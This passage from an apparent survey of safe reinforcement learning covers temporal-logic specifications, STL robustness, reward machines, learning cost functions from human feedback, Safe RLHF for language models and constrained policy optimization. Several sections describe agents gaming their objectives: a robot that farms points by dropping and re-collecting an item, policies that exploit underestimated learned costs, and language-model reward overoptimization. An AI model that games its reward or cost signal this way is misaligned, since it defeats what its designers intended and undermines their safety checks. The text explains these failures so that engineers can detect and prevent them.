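$$\Gamma_i=\prod_{t=0}^{i-1}\gamma(q_t),\qquad \gamma(q)=\begin{cases}\gamma&\text{if }q\text{ is accepting,}\\1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Now A is worth 100 and B is worth 60, so the agent chooses A. The result is still approximate in general, because a run can visit accepting states several times before it fails. The paper proves that the chosen policy's probability of success is within $2\ln(1/\gamma)\,O$ of the best possible, where $O$ is the largest expected number of such visits under any policy. The designer rarely knows $O$ in advance, but if it is 5, a discount of 0.99 allows a loss of up to 10 percentage points, and 0.999 reduces this to 1.

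The approximation becomes exact for safety properties. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a shielding method, applies the same idea to a cost on marked states. The cost is not discounted before a violation, and the automaton stays in a marked state forever afterwards, so every violating run has a total cost of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, regardless of when the violation occurs. Multiplying the expected cost by $1-\gamma$ gives the probability of a violation.

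Eventual discounting also removes any incentive to finish quickly. A drone that lands after 10,000 steps satisfies $F\,\textit{land}$ just as fully as one that lands after 10, so an operator who cares about time must write the deadline into the formula.

### Measuring the margin

LTL reduces a distance or a speed to a true-or-false label. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with the numbers directly and puts time intervals on its operators, so "within 30 steps" becomes $F_{[1,30]}$. It also has a second interpretation, robustness ($\rho$), which measures by how much a signal meets or misses a requirement. For a condition such as $x\ge c$, the robustness is $x-c$. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller value, and "or" takes the larger. $G$ takes the minimum over its interval and $F$ the maximum. The signal satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result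 is negative.

Suppose a drone must stay at least 2 metres from any wall for five steps and come within 1 metre of the landing pad at least once during those steps.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to wall (m) | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 | |
| Margin (distance − 2) | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | minimum: 0.5 |
| Distance to pad (m) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | |
| Margin (1 − distance) | −8 | −5 | −2 | 0.2 | −1 | maximum: 0.2 |

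The whole requirement has a robustness of min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2 metres. The drone would still have met the requirement if every distance had been wrong by up to 19 centimetres. If the drone had passed 1.2 metres from a wall at step 2, the robustness would have been −0.8 metres.

This number is useful for training because it distinguishes a near miss from a disaster. But it scores a whole stretch of flight, and designers who want feedback at every step often add up the margins instead. The flight that passes 1.2 metres from a wall has wall margins of 3, 2, −0.8, 1 and 4, which sum to 9.2. A flight that stays 2.5 metres from the wall throughout has a margin of 0.5 at each of the five steps, which sums to only 2.5, so an agent that maximizes the sum prefers the flight that breaks the rule.

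Using the true robustness avoids this error, but when it is averaged across flights, wide margins on most flights can hide violations on the rest. Averaging only the shortfall, $\max(-\rho,0)$, prevents this, though the constraint still limits the average depth of violations and not how often they happen.

The minimum and maximum also give little guidance. In the table, flying further from the wall at step 0 doesn't change the result. Designers can replace them with smooth functions that respond to every step, but these may get the sign wrong. If a drone hovers 1.5 metres from the pad for all five steps, every margin is −0.5 and so is the maximum. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials, a common smooth substitute, gives about +1.1, which would count as success. The exact formula should remain the final test even if training uses an approximation.

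### Reward machines

A reward machine applies the same idea to the task itself. It is an automaton that issues a reward on each transition, so the reward can depend on what the agent has already done. Goodall and colleagues describe a robot that must collect three items, press a button once and then avoid a dangerous zone. A reward machine for this task could count the items from zero to three and move to a further state when the robot presses the button. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that a simple reward machine can also encode a safety rule, but most research on these machines concerns tasks. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with STL.

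Designers often add rewards for partial progress, since a reward only at the end gives the agent little to learn from. Goodall and colleagues warn that this can encourage the agent to stop halfway or go in circles. For example, suppose a robot earns a point for each item it collects, and dropping an item moves the state machine back one state. The robot can then keep earning points by dropping and collecting the same item. Deducting the point when it drops the item removes this incentive.

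### What an agent can learn from finite data

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that when an agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is possible only for finitary formulas, those that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. PAC learning requires that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, the algorithm return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The algorithm must do so in every environment, and the number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

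The proof uses two environments that look almost identical. In both, a hovering drone has two actions, and each usually leaves it where it is. In one environment, the left action has a small probability $p$ of taking it to a landing pad, and the right action has the same probability of taking it to a trap. The other environment swaps the two. Until the drone leaves its starting point at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in and can only guess. To succeed in both with probability $1-\delta$, it needs at least

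$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta=0.1$, that is about 1,600 samples if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if it is one in a million. Since nobody tells the agent $p$, no finite number is always enough. The argument applies to "eventually reach the pad" and equally to "never enter the trap", one of the simplest safety properties. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing algorithms and found that the number of samples they needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

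A finite horizon removes the difficulty because rare events matter less. Over an unlimited flight, the wrong action eventually leads the drone to the trap with certainty. If the drone must avoid the trap for only 100 steps and $p$ is one in a million, the probability of reaching it is at most 0.01%. The agent may never observe this danger, but ignoring it does little harm.

A rule with a deadline is not necessarily finitary. "Once loaded, land within 30 steps" applies to every loading, however late, so no fixed number of steps is enough to confirm that the drone will always obey it. The rule becomes finitary if it applies only to the first 1,000 steps, and this limit loses little for a drone with a limited battery.

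Later work keeps the infinite horizon and adds information about the environment. The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) meets the PAC standard for any LTL formula if it is given the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time, which is roughly how long a run must be before it almost certainly shows the pattern that it will repeat forever. An engineer who does not know this time can calculate an upper bound from the smallest non-zero transition probability, but the bound is very loose. For 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 600 billion steps.

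*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses a guess for the smallest probability instead. The algorithm works in stages. At stage $k$, it assumes a smallest probability of $1/2^k$ and sets its tolerance and failure probability to the same value. The guess is eventually low enough, and the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages go wrong. After some stage, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. But that stage depends on unknown properties of the environment, so an operator cannot tell whether training has reached it.

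Another approach assumes a simulator that can sample any action from any state. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives near-optimal sample guarantees in this setting for tasks where the agent must keep returning to certain states. The simulator alone is not enough, because Yang and colleagues' impossibility result also applies to learners that have one. For an engineer who needs a guarantee from a known amount of data, a fixed mission length is usually the easiest assumption to defend.

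### Errors in the requirement

An automaton enforces the formula that the engineers wrote, even when they meant something else. A common fault is a formula that the drone satisfies for an irrelevant reason. A drone that never loads a parcel obeys the loading rule on every flight, so a test report of 100% compliance means little unless it also counts how often a deadline started. Missing brackets can have the same effect. The formula $G\,\textit{load}\to X\,\textit{land}$ applies only to a drone that loads at every step, so practically every flight satisfies it.

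Errors in the labels are harder to see because the formula itself is correct. Suppose a programmer defines *land* as "the drone is on the ground" instead of "the drone has just touched down". A drone that loads at a warehouse is still on the ground one step later, so the automaton cancels the deadline before take-off. The drone can then fly for hours without triggering a violation. Engineers can find such errors by replaying recorded flights, comparing the labels with what people saw happen, and checking each point where the automaton changed state.

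A formula can also omit cases. The loading rule allows the drone to land on a motorway and still requires a landing if the drone has dropped its parcel. A good way to find these gaps is to write short example flights, ask the operator which ones are acceptable, and run them through the automaton. For the one-step rule, six examples would cover every row of the transition table. Tools can also generate flights that the automaton accepts, so the operator can look for any that should be forbidden.

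### Translating plain language into logic

Few operators can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried to automate the translation from natural language. A translator can produce valid formulas much more reliably than correct ones. In tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that combines a neural network with symbolic checks, 93.7% of the outputs were valid LTL, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. The system also checks that some sequence satisfies the formula and that the formula isn't trivial. About 86% of outputs passed all the checks, so at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed had the wrong meaning.

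General-purpose language models did worse on the same test. Given five examples, GPT-4o was correct 14.7% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 12.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

Part of the difficulty is connecting words to events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests the steps of translation separately. The paper found that existing systems relied on someone having already replaced phrases such as "picks up the parcel" with symbols, and did this poorly themselves. A wrong replacement produces the same kind of labelling error as a programmer's wrong definition of *land*. The benchmark has only 43 underlying templates, so it covers a limited range of rules.

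*LTLGuard* (2026) helps smaller models translate into LTL by restricting their output to valid syntax and showing them similar translated examples. Combining the two methods tended to improve semantic accuracy the most, especially for models that were weak in temporal logic.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested language models on 15 requirements from real project documents, too few to estimate an error rate precisely. It also had each model explain which phrase of the requirement corresponds to which part of the formula. These explanations can help an operator notice a missing condition, but they may be wrong, so the operator should still test the formula on example flights.

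## Learning the cost from examples and feedback

People who watch a recording of a drone flying over a crowded park can often tell that it flew too aggressively, but may not be able to say which combination of height, speed and distance made it so. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A fixed cost for each second outside the lane would therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

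When nobody can write the cost function, engineers can fit one to people's judgements. The data may be verdicts on whole flights, recordings that someone has marked as bad, demonstrations by careful operators, or comparisons between two outputs. The type of data affects what the learned cost means, and in particular whether a limit on it is meaningful.

### Verdicts on whole trajectories

A trajectory is the record of an episode's states and actions. A CMDP needs a cost for each step, but a reviewer who watches a 1,000-step flight and rejects the whole flight has not identified which steps were at fault.

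In TraCeS, a neural network gives each step a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that a reviewer would accept the trajectory:

$$p(\tau)=\prod_t f_t.$$

Since no factor exceeds 1, the probability can never rise during a flight. This builds in the assumption that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation. The network also carries a summary of earlier steps, so the same action can receive different factors in different circumstances. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, where $y$ is 1 for an accepted trajectory and 0 for a rejected one:

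$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[y\log p(\tau)+(1-y)\log(1-p(\tau))\big].$$

An accepted flight pushes all its factors towards 1. A rejected flight must have at least one low factor, and comparison with accepted flights narrows down which step it belongs to, because a step equally common in both kinds of flight gives little information about violations.

The cost of a step is $-\log f_t$. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.98, the predicted probability of acceptance is 0.19 and the costs are 0.01, 1.61 and 0.02. An operator who wants reviewers to accept at least 90% of flights sets a limit of $-\log 0.9\approx 0.105$ on the expected total cost, and any standard CMDP algorithm can then train the policy.

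This limit is conservative. If 95% of flights have $p=1$ and the rest have $p=0.01$, the average probability of acceptance is 95%, but the average cost is 0.23, so the policy exceeds the limit. The limit also applies to predicted acceptance, so it controls real acceptance only if the network's predictions are accurate for the flights that the current policy produces.

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated control tasks. They generated the verdicts from a hidden cost with a limit of 25 per episode and showed the agent neither the cost nor the limit. The trained policies had a mean cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, while a simpler cost estimator failed on seven. TraCeS used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled trajectories per task. With only 1,000, it still met the limit on every task, while the simpler estimator failed on ten. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, TraCeS earned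 about a fifth less reward than a standard algorithm that knew the true cost. A mean below 25 does not show that 90% of episodes were acceptable, especially on a task where the mean was 24.7.

In the paper's small test with human feedback, a reviewer labelled whether HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. After 100 labels per training run, 67% of the trajectories from TraCeS avoided a fall, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods. The results varied widely across the three training runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

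A reviewer could also give a score instead of a yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) models the probability of each possible score from features of the whole trajectory. It proves that the error in the estimated value shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of scored episodes. The method learns a reward and assumes that the transition probabilities are known, but such scores could also help a cost model learn that injuring a bystander is worse than scraping a wall.

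### Recordings of what to avoid

Companies often have recordings of accidents and complaints, and a much larger archive that nobody has reviewed. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns offline from 50 trajectories marked as undesirable and 200 unlabelled ones, with no reward or cost information in either set.

SafeMIL compares groups of trajectories, which it calls bags. A cost network $\hat c$ gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag $B$ with $K$ trajectories is their average discounted cost:

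$$S(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

The loss trains the network to give a bag of undesirable trajectories a higher score than an unlabelled bag:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{S(B_{\text{bad}})}}{e^{S(B_{\text{bad}})}+e^{S(B_{\text{unlabelled}})}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into the probability that one item ranks above the other. Bags help because some unlabelled trajectories are also bad. If 30% of the unlabelled trajectories are good, a bag of 16 contains at least one good trajectory 99.7% of the time. In the experiments, each bag held 128 segments of 5 or 10 steps. The agent then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

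The paper measured how much each policy's cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. A negative number means the policy had a lower cost than the reference.

| Task | SafeMIL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.2 | 60.4 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.9 | 25.7 |
| Reaching goals among hazards | 5.6 | 10.3 |
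| Circling inside boundaries | 39.2 | 4.8 |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | −10.3 | −15.4 |

SafeMIL had some bad episodes even on tasks where it did well. In the worst 20% of Swimmer episodes, its cost exceeded the reference by 56. The data were also unusually easy to separate, because the unlabelled set contained only trajectories from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the original dataset. For the Walker, these quarters averaged costs of 12 and 325.

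The same team's next method allows every level of cost in the unlabelled data. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, keep the Bradley–Terry comparison but add a contrastive loss, which encourages the network to represent steps from the same segment similarly. They also train a second network, $Q_{\hat c}$, to predict the future cost of an action, and the policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\hat c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

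The first term imitates the recorded actions and the second penalises high predicted cost from the start of an episode. The paper reports a cost almost 2.8 times lower than the best alternative's across six tasks. The learned cost tracked the true total cost well on three tasks and only partly on the other three.

Both methods make it hard to set a cost limit. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences in cost between segments, so adding 0.1 to the cost of every step leaves it unchanged when all segments have the same length. The data therefore do not determine what total cost is acceptable. In OSIL, a hand-chosen coefficient sets the weight of safety against imitation, and the results on the circling task were sensitive to it. The policy may be safer than the recordings, but nobody can translate its learned cost into a limit such as three crashes per hundred flights. TraCeS avoids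 this problem because its verdicts mark the boundary of what is acceptable.

The network may also learn a feature that merely accompanies harm. In the data for OSIL, the undesirable Walker trajectories earned an average reward of 4,007, while the rest earned 2,810. This correlation matters little on a task with a speed limit, because speed causes both the reward and the violation. On other tasks, a network could assign a high cost to safe behavior because it earns a high reward. This may partly explain why OSIL earned less reward with its learned cost than with the true cost on the goal and button tasks.

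### Demonstrations by people who obey the rule

Sometimes the only data are examples of safe behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as the task of inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow from their demonstrations. The usual starting point is a method by Malik and colleagues from 2021, which *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. It assumes that the experts' reward $r$ is known and trains a network $\phi(\tau)$ to estimate whether a trajectory is permitted. The model assumes that experts choose trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{r(\tau)}\phi(\tau)$. For $n$ demonstrations, the part of the loss that depends on $\phi$ is

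$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\phi(\tau_i)+\log\sum_{\tau}e^{r(\tau)}\phi(\tau).$$

The first term raises $\phi$ on the demonstrations, and the second lowers it on other trajectories, especially those that would have earned a high reward. If an expert passed up an obvious gain, the method infers that a constraint forbade it.

This reasoning depends on the assumed reward being accurate. Suppose drivers can cross a town by a bridge road with a reward of −1 or a longer ring road with a reward of −2, and ten drivers all take the ring road. If both roads were permitted, each driver would have a 27% chance of choosing the ring road under the model. All ten would then choose it only about twice in a million times, which is strong evidence that the bridge road is forbidden.

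Now suppose traffic on the bridge road reduces its reward to −4. Without any ban, each driver would choose the ring road 88% of the time, and all ten would do so 28% of the time, so their choices are now very weak evidence of a ban. But if the engineers' reward function leaves out the traffic, the learner still uses a reward of −1 and infers a ban that may not exist. Missing a real ban is more dangerous. A ban on a slow road barely changes the drivers' choices, so the learner can miss it, and the agent may take that road once the traffic clears.

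Even with the right reward, maximum likelihood favours inferring a ban, because ruling out the alternatives makes the observed choices certain instead of likely. The constraint with the highest likelihood forbids everything that no expert did. Designers therefore penalise constraints that forbid too much, and in ambiguous cases the strength of this penalty determines which constraint is inferred. The demonstrations also do not show how far a ban extends. For example, a closed bridge, a closed road or a weight limit could each explain the same ten journeys.

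*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) defines a set of feasible constraints instead of a single one, and proposes ways to explore the environment that reduce the error in the estimated cost. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) estimates a probability distribution over candidate constraints. A cautious designer could use this distribution to block any road with, say, at least a 10% chance of being forbidden.

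Most methods alternate between two steps, as *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes. One step looks for the constraint that best separates the learner's behaviour from the expert's:

$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\;J_c(\hat\pi)-J_c(\pi_E).$$

Each round trains a new policy $\hat\pi$ to maximise reward under the current cost constraint. If the new policy finds a high-reward action that the expert $\pi_E$ never takes, the next round assigns that action a cost. This repeated training takes a lot of computation, and outside a simulator it can involve real constraint violations.

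Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid further exploration. Their method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at a constrained optimum under standard assumptions. Suppose a drone earns more reward the faster it flies, yet every demonstration flies at exactly 12 metres per second. If the demonstrations are optimal, a constraint must be cancelling the incentive to speed up, so the boundary lies at 12. The conditions express this with a multiplier $\lambda$, which measures how strongly the constraint $c(s,a)\le 0$ pushes back:

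$$c(s,a)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\,c(s,a)=0.$$

A further condition requires the gradient of the reward to balance those of the constraint and the dynamics. The training loss penalises departures from all these conditions. The method also learns a local model of the dynamics from the demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. It treats these as examples of what the constraint forbids, without anyone having to carry them out. The paper reports better safety and data efficiency than earlier offline methods in simulated robot tasks. But the method depends on good demonstrations, because a pilot who flies slowly out of habit can look like one obeying a speed limit.

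*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines reward and estimated safety in a single value for each action. This makes the policy less conservative, but a high-reward trajectory may include unsafe steps. *ILCL* (2025) learns temporal-logic constraints, such as rules about the order of events.

### Reward and cost models for language models

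A language model can be treated as a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Each preference combines judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous question may score well.

Dai and colleagues separated the two in *Safe RLHF* (2023), which introduced the CMDP's division between reward and cost to this setting. Annotators compared responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. For a prompt $x$, a more harmful response $y_1$ and a less harmful response $y_2$, the loss for the cost model $C$ is

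$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)+\log\sigma\big(l_1C(x,y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(l_2C(x,y_2)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and each label $l_i$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison again. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which supplies the boundary that comparisons alone cannot. After three rounds of training under a limit on expected cost, the share of harmful responses on the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53% for the original 7-billion-parameter model to about 2.5%.

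The limit applies to the average over prompts, so very safe responses can offset a harmful one. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng and colleagues instead applied the limit to each prompt.

Chittepu and colleagues kept separate reward and cost models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), but trained against a deliberately stricter version of the cost limit. The trained model must then pass a statistical test of whether its expected cost is within the original limit. The test accounts for the limited number of prompts, but it doesn't correct errors in the cost model, such as a low score for a harmful response.

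*SafeDPO* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no separate models. It reorders the preference data so that a safe response always ranks above an unsafe one, then trains the language model directly on the result. This is simpler and leaves no cost model for training to exploit, but an auditor has no explicit cost to inspect and an operator has no limit to tighten.

### Low estimates attract the policy

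Suppose 100 routes all have a true cost of 5, and the cost model's estimates are correct on average but have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 2.5. A drone that chooses the route with the lowest estimated cost will choose the one the model underestimates most. That route will appear to meet a limit of 3, although every route exceeds it.

An ordinary test set can miss this problem because the model's average error is close to zero on randomly chosen routes. To detect it, the engineers need to collect new trajectories from the trained policy, have people label them, and compare the labels with the model's predictions. A predicted acceptance rate of 95% and a real one of 70% would show that the policy has learned to produce trajectories that the model wrongly rates as acceptable. Repeating the comparison during training shows whether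 the difference is growing.

Much of the direct evidence that optimisers exploit errors in learned objectives comes from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a small model, the score it gave kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. An optimiser can exploit an underestimated cost in the same way as an overestimated reward.

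One remedy is to train several cost models and use the highest estimate. With five models whose errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 combined estimates in the example rises from 2.5 to about 4.7. In practice, errors are rarely independent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) found that cautious combinations of reward models greatly reduced the problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles reduced it but did not eliminate it, because all the models can make the same mistake. For example, if no training flight went near a power line, all five cost models may assign a low cost to flying near one.

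Another remedy is to keep labelling trajectories as the policy changes. TraCeS does this and selects those where its cost estimate is most uncertain. With 1,000 labels, this approach met the cost limit on all 12 tasks, whereas random selection exceeded it on two, with mean costs of about 31. Random selection produced lower costs on several of the other tasks.

### Labels miss rare harm

A random sample of flights may include no example of a rare harm, whether the sample is used for training or testing. If one flight in a thousand causes a serious incident, a model that accepts every flight is still about 99.9% accurate. Engineers should therefore report the share of violations that the model catches, and stage rare violations in a simulator to measure it. Even if the model catches all 30 violations in a staged test, its true miss rate could still be about 10%.

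Every method that learns from bad examples depends on how well those examples cover unsafe behaviour. On the circling task, OSIL became less safe as the number of undesirable trajectories fell from 50 to 5. Mixing low-reward trajectories into the undesirable set made high-cost behaviour scarce in it, and none of the methods tested learned a safe policy. Asking for labels where the model is uncertain helps only if its uncertainty estimates are reliable, so the training data should deliberately include examples of known hazards.

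Wrong labels also make the learned policy less safe. Low and colleagues describe their method as robust to moderate label noise, but results differed by task. For a hopping robot, flipping 5% of labels raised the mean cost from 18 to 34, above the limit of 25. With 20% flipped, three of the four robots tested exceeded the limit.

### Credit falls on the wrong step

Suppose a drone usually brakes hard just before a collision. Braking is then common in rejected flights, so a cost model may penalise it. Because braking is a reliable sign of trouble, the model can accurately predict whether a held-out flight was rejected, but a policy trained to minimise the learned cost learns not to brake.

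To find this error, engineers need labels for individual steps in at least a small set of flights. Low and colleagues could compare the learned cost with the hidden true cost in their simulations. The learned cost tended to peak near the step at which the true total crossed the limit, and it was low at steps with no true cost. When the feedback consists of human verdicts, reviewers can mark the moment a flight became unacceptable. In a simulator, engineers can run a stronger test by replaying the same approach with and without braking and checking whether the model assigns the collision a lower cost.

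Verdicts at intermediate checkpoints narrow down when a violation happened. If a flight is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40. HalfCheetah had a mean cost of 21 when trained with 1,000 trajectories labelled every 20 steps, and 51 when trained with five times as many trajectories labelled only at the end of each episode. Two of the other three robots in that test stayed within the limit without checkpoints, so a small batch of each kind of label is worth trying before paying reviewers for thousands.

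## Training a policy under a cost limit

Most algorithms for constrained training still subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, but they adjust the penalty automatically. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the policy's cost, then raises the penalty if the cost is over the limit and lowers it if the cost is under. The designer sets the limit and doesn't have to guess which penalty will keep the cost within it.

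### The multiplier as a price

This is the Lagrangian method. It combines reward and cost in one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

$\lambda$ is called the Lagrange multiplier, and Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the price of violating the constraint. When $\lambda = 2$, one unit of cost cancels two units of reward. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the best policy for a fixed $\lambda$ maximises the ordinary reward $r-\lambda c$, so any standard algorithm can search for it.

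Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Researchers call this primal-dual training, because the policy is the "primal" variable and the price the "dual" one.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the step size is 0.05 and the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0. If the first policy has a cost of 60, the multiplier rises by 0.05 × 35 to 1.75. The next policy has a cost of 40, which is lower but still above the limit, so the multiplier rises to 2.5. The third policy has a cost of 10, and the multiplier drops back to 1.75. The policy trained with that multiplier earlier had a cost of 40, so the next one may exceed the limit again. If costs keep alternating between 40 and 10, they average 25, but every second policy exceeds the limit by 15.

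### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose a drone can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, or a slow route with a reward of 4 and no cost, and its average cost must not exceed 1. The best policy takes each route half the time, which gives an average reward of 7 at an average cost of 1. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the fast route is worth $10-2\lambda$ and the slow route is worth 4, so the drone should always take the fast route when $\lambda<3$ and always take the slow route when $\lambda>3$. At $\lambda=3$ the routes tie and every mix is equally good. As with the fixed penalty for the shortcut, no value of $\lambda$ makes the even mix the single best choice.

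Primal-dual training therefore tends to oscillate around a Lagrange multiplier of 3. With a step size of 0.5 and a starting multiplier of 2.75, the drone flies fast, the multiplier rises to 3.25, the drone flies slowly, and the multiplier returns to 2.75. A smaller step size reduces the swings in the multiplier, but the route still changes completely whenever the multiplier crosses 3.

A neural network can shift its probabilities gradually, but this alone does not stop the oscillation. Let $p$ be the probability of the fast route. Training raises $p$ while the Lagrange multiplier is below 3, and the multiplier falls while $p$ is below one half. The multiplier is therefore at its lowest when $p$ reaches one half, so $p$ keeps rising past the target. It starts to fall only after the multiplier has climbed above 3, and by then the policy has been over the cost limit for some time.

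Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $\mathcal{L}$ that any policy can reach for a given multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. No policy within the cost limit can earn more reward than $g(\lambda)$. In the example, $g(\lambda)=\max(10-\lambda,\,4+\lambda)$ has its minimum at $\lambda=3$, where it equals 7, the reward of the best mix. This equality between the minimum of $g$ and the best reward within the limit is called strong duality, and it holds for finite CMDPs under standard conditions.

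Strong duality gives the right Lagrange multiplier and the best achievable reward, but not necessarily the right policy. At a multiplier of 3, for example, "always fly fast" scores as well as the even mix. The result also assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy for each multiplier, which a neural network may fail to do, and it doesn't limit the cost of the policies that the algorithm tries during training.

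One remedy is to save policies during training and pick one at random before each flight. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues instead add the multiplier to the state and keep updating it while the trained policy runs. They prove that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy. In the route example, the drone would alternate between fast and slow flights, so its cost would meet the limit only on average.

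### Limiting the size of each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, usually called CPO, that tries to respect the limit at every update. It estimates how a small change to the policy would affect reward and cost, then chooses the best change that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. *TRC* (2023) writes out the problem that CPO solves at each step. With the cost limit written as $d$, it is

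$$\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}A(s,a)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}A_c(s,a)\Big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\text{KL}}\le\delta.$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more reward an action brings than the old policy's average in that state, and $A_c$ is the same for cost. The expectations use data from the old policy $\pi$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\bar D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. Limiting it keeps the new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one, where the estimates are more accurate.

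The paper first derived an update with a strict guarantee, but its steps were too small to be practical. The trust region allows larger steps in exchange for a weaker guarantee, which bounds how far one update can exceed the limit:

$$J_c(\pi')\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost that following the new policy for one step can cause in any state. If $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c$ is only 0.01, the bound permits a cost 14 above the limit.

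Estimation errors can add to the violation. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a later method of the same kind, shrinks each step until its estimates satisfy the constraint. If no step in the trust region can satisfy it, the algorithm makes a recovery update that only reduces cost. *CSPO* describes C-TRPO, a 2025 successor to CPO that builds the constraint into the trust region, so updates become more cautious near the limit.

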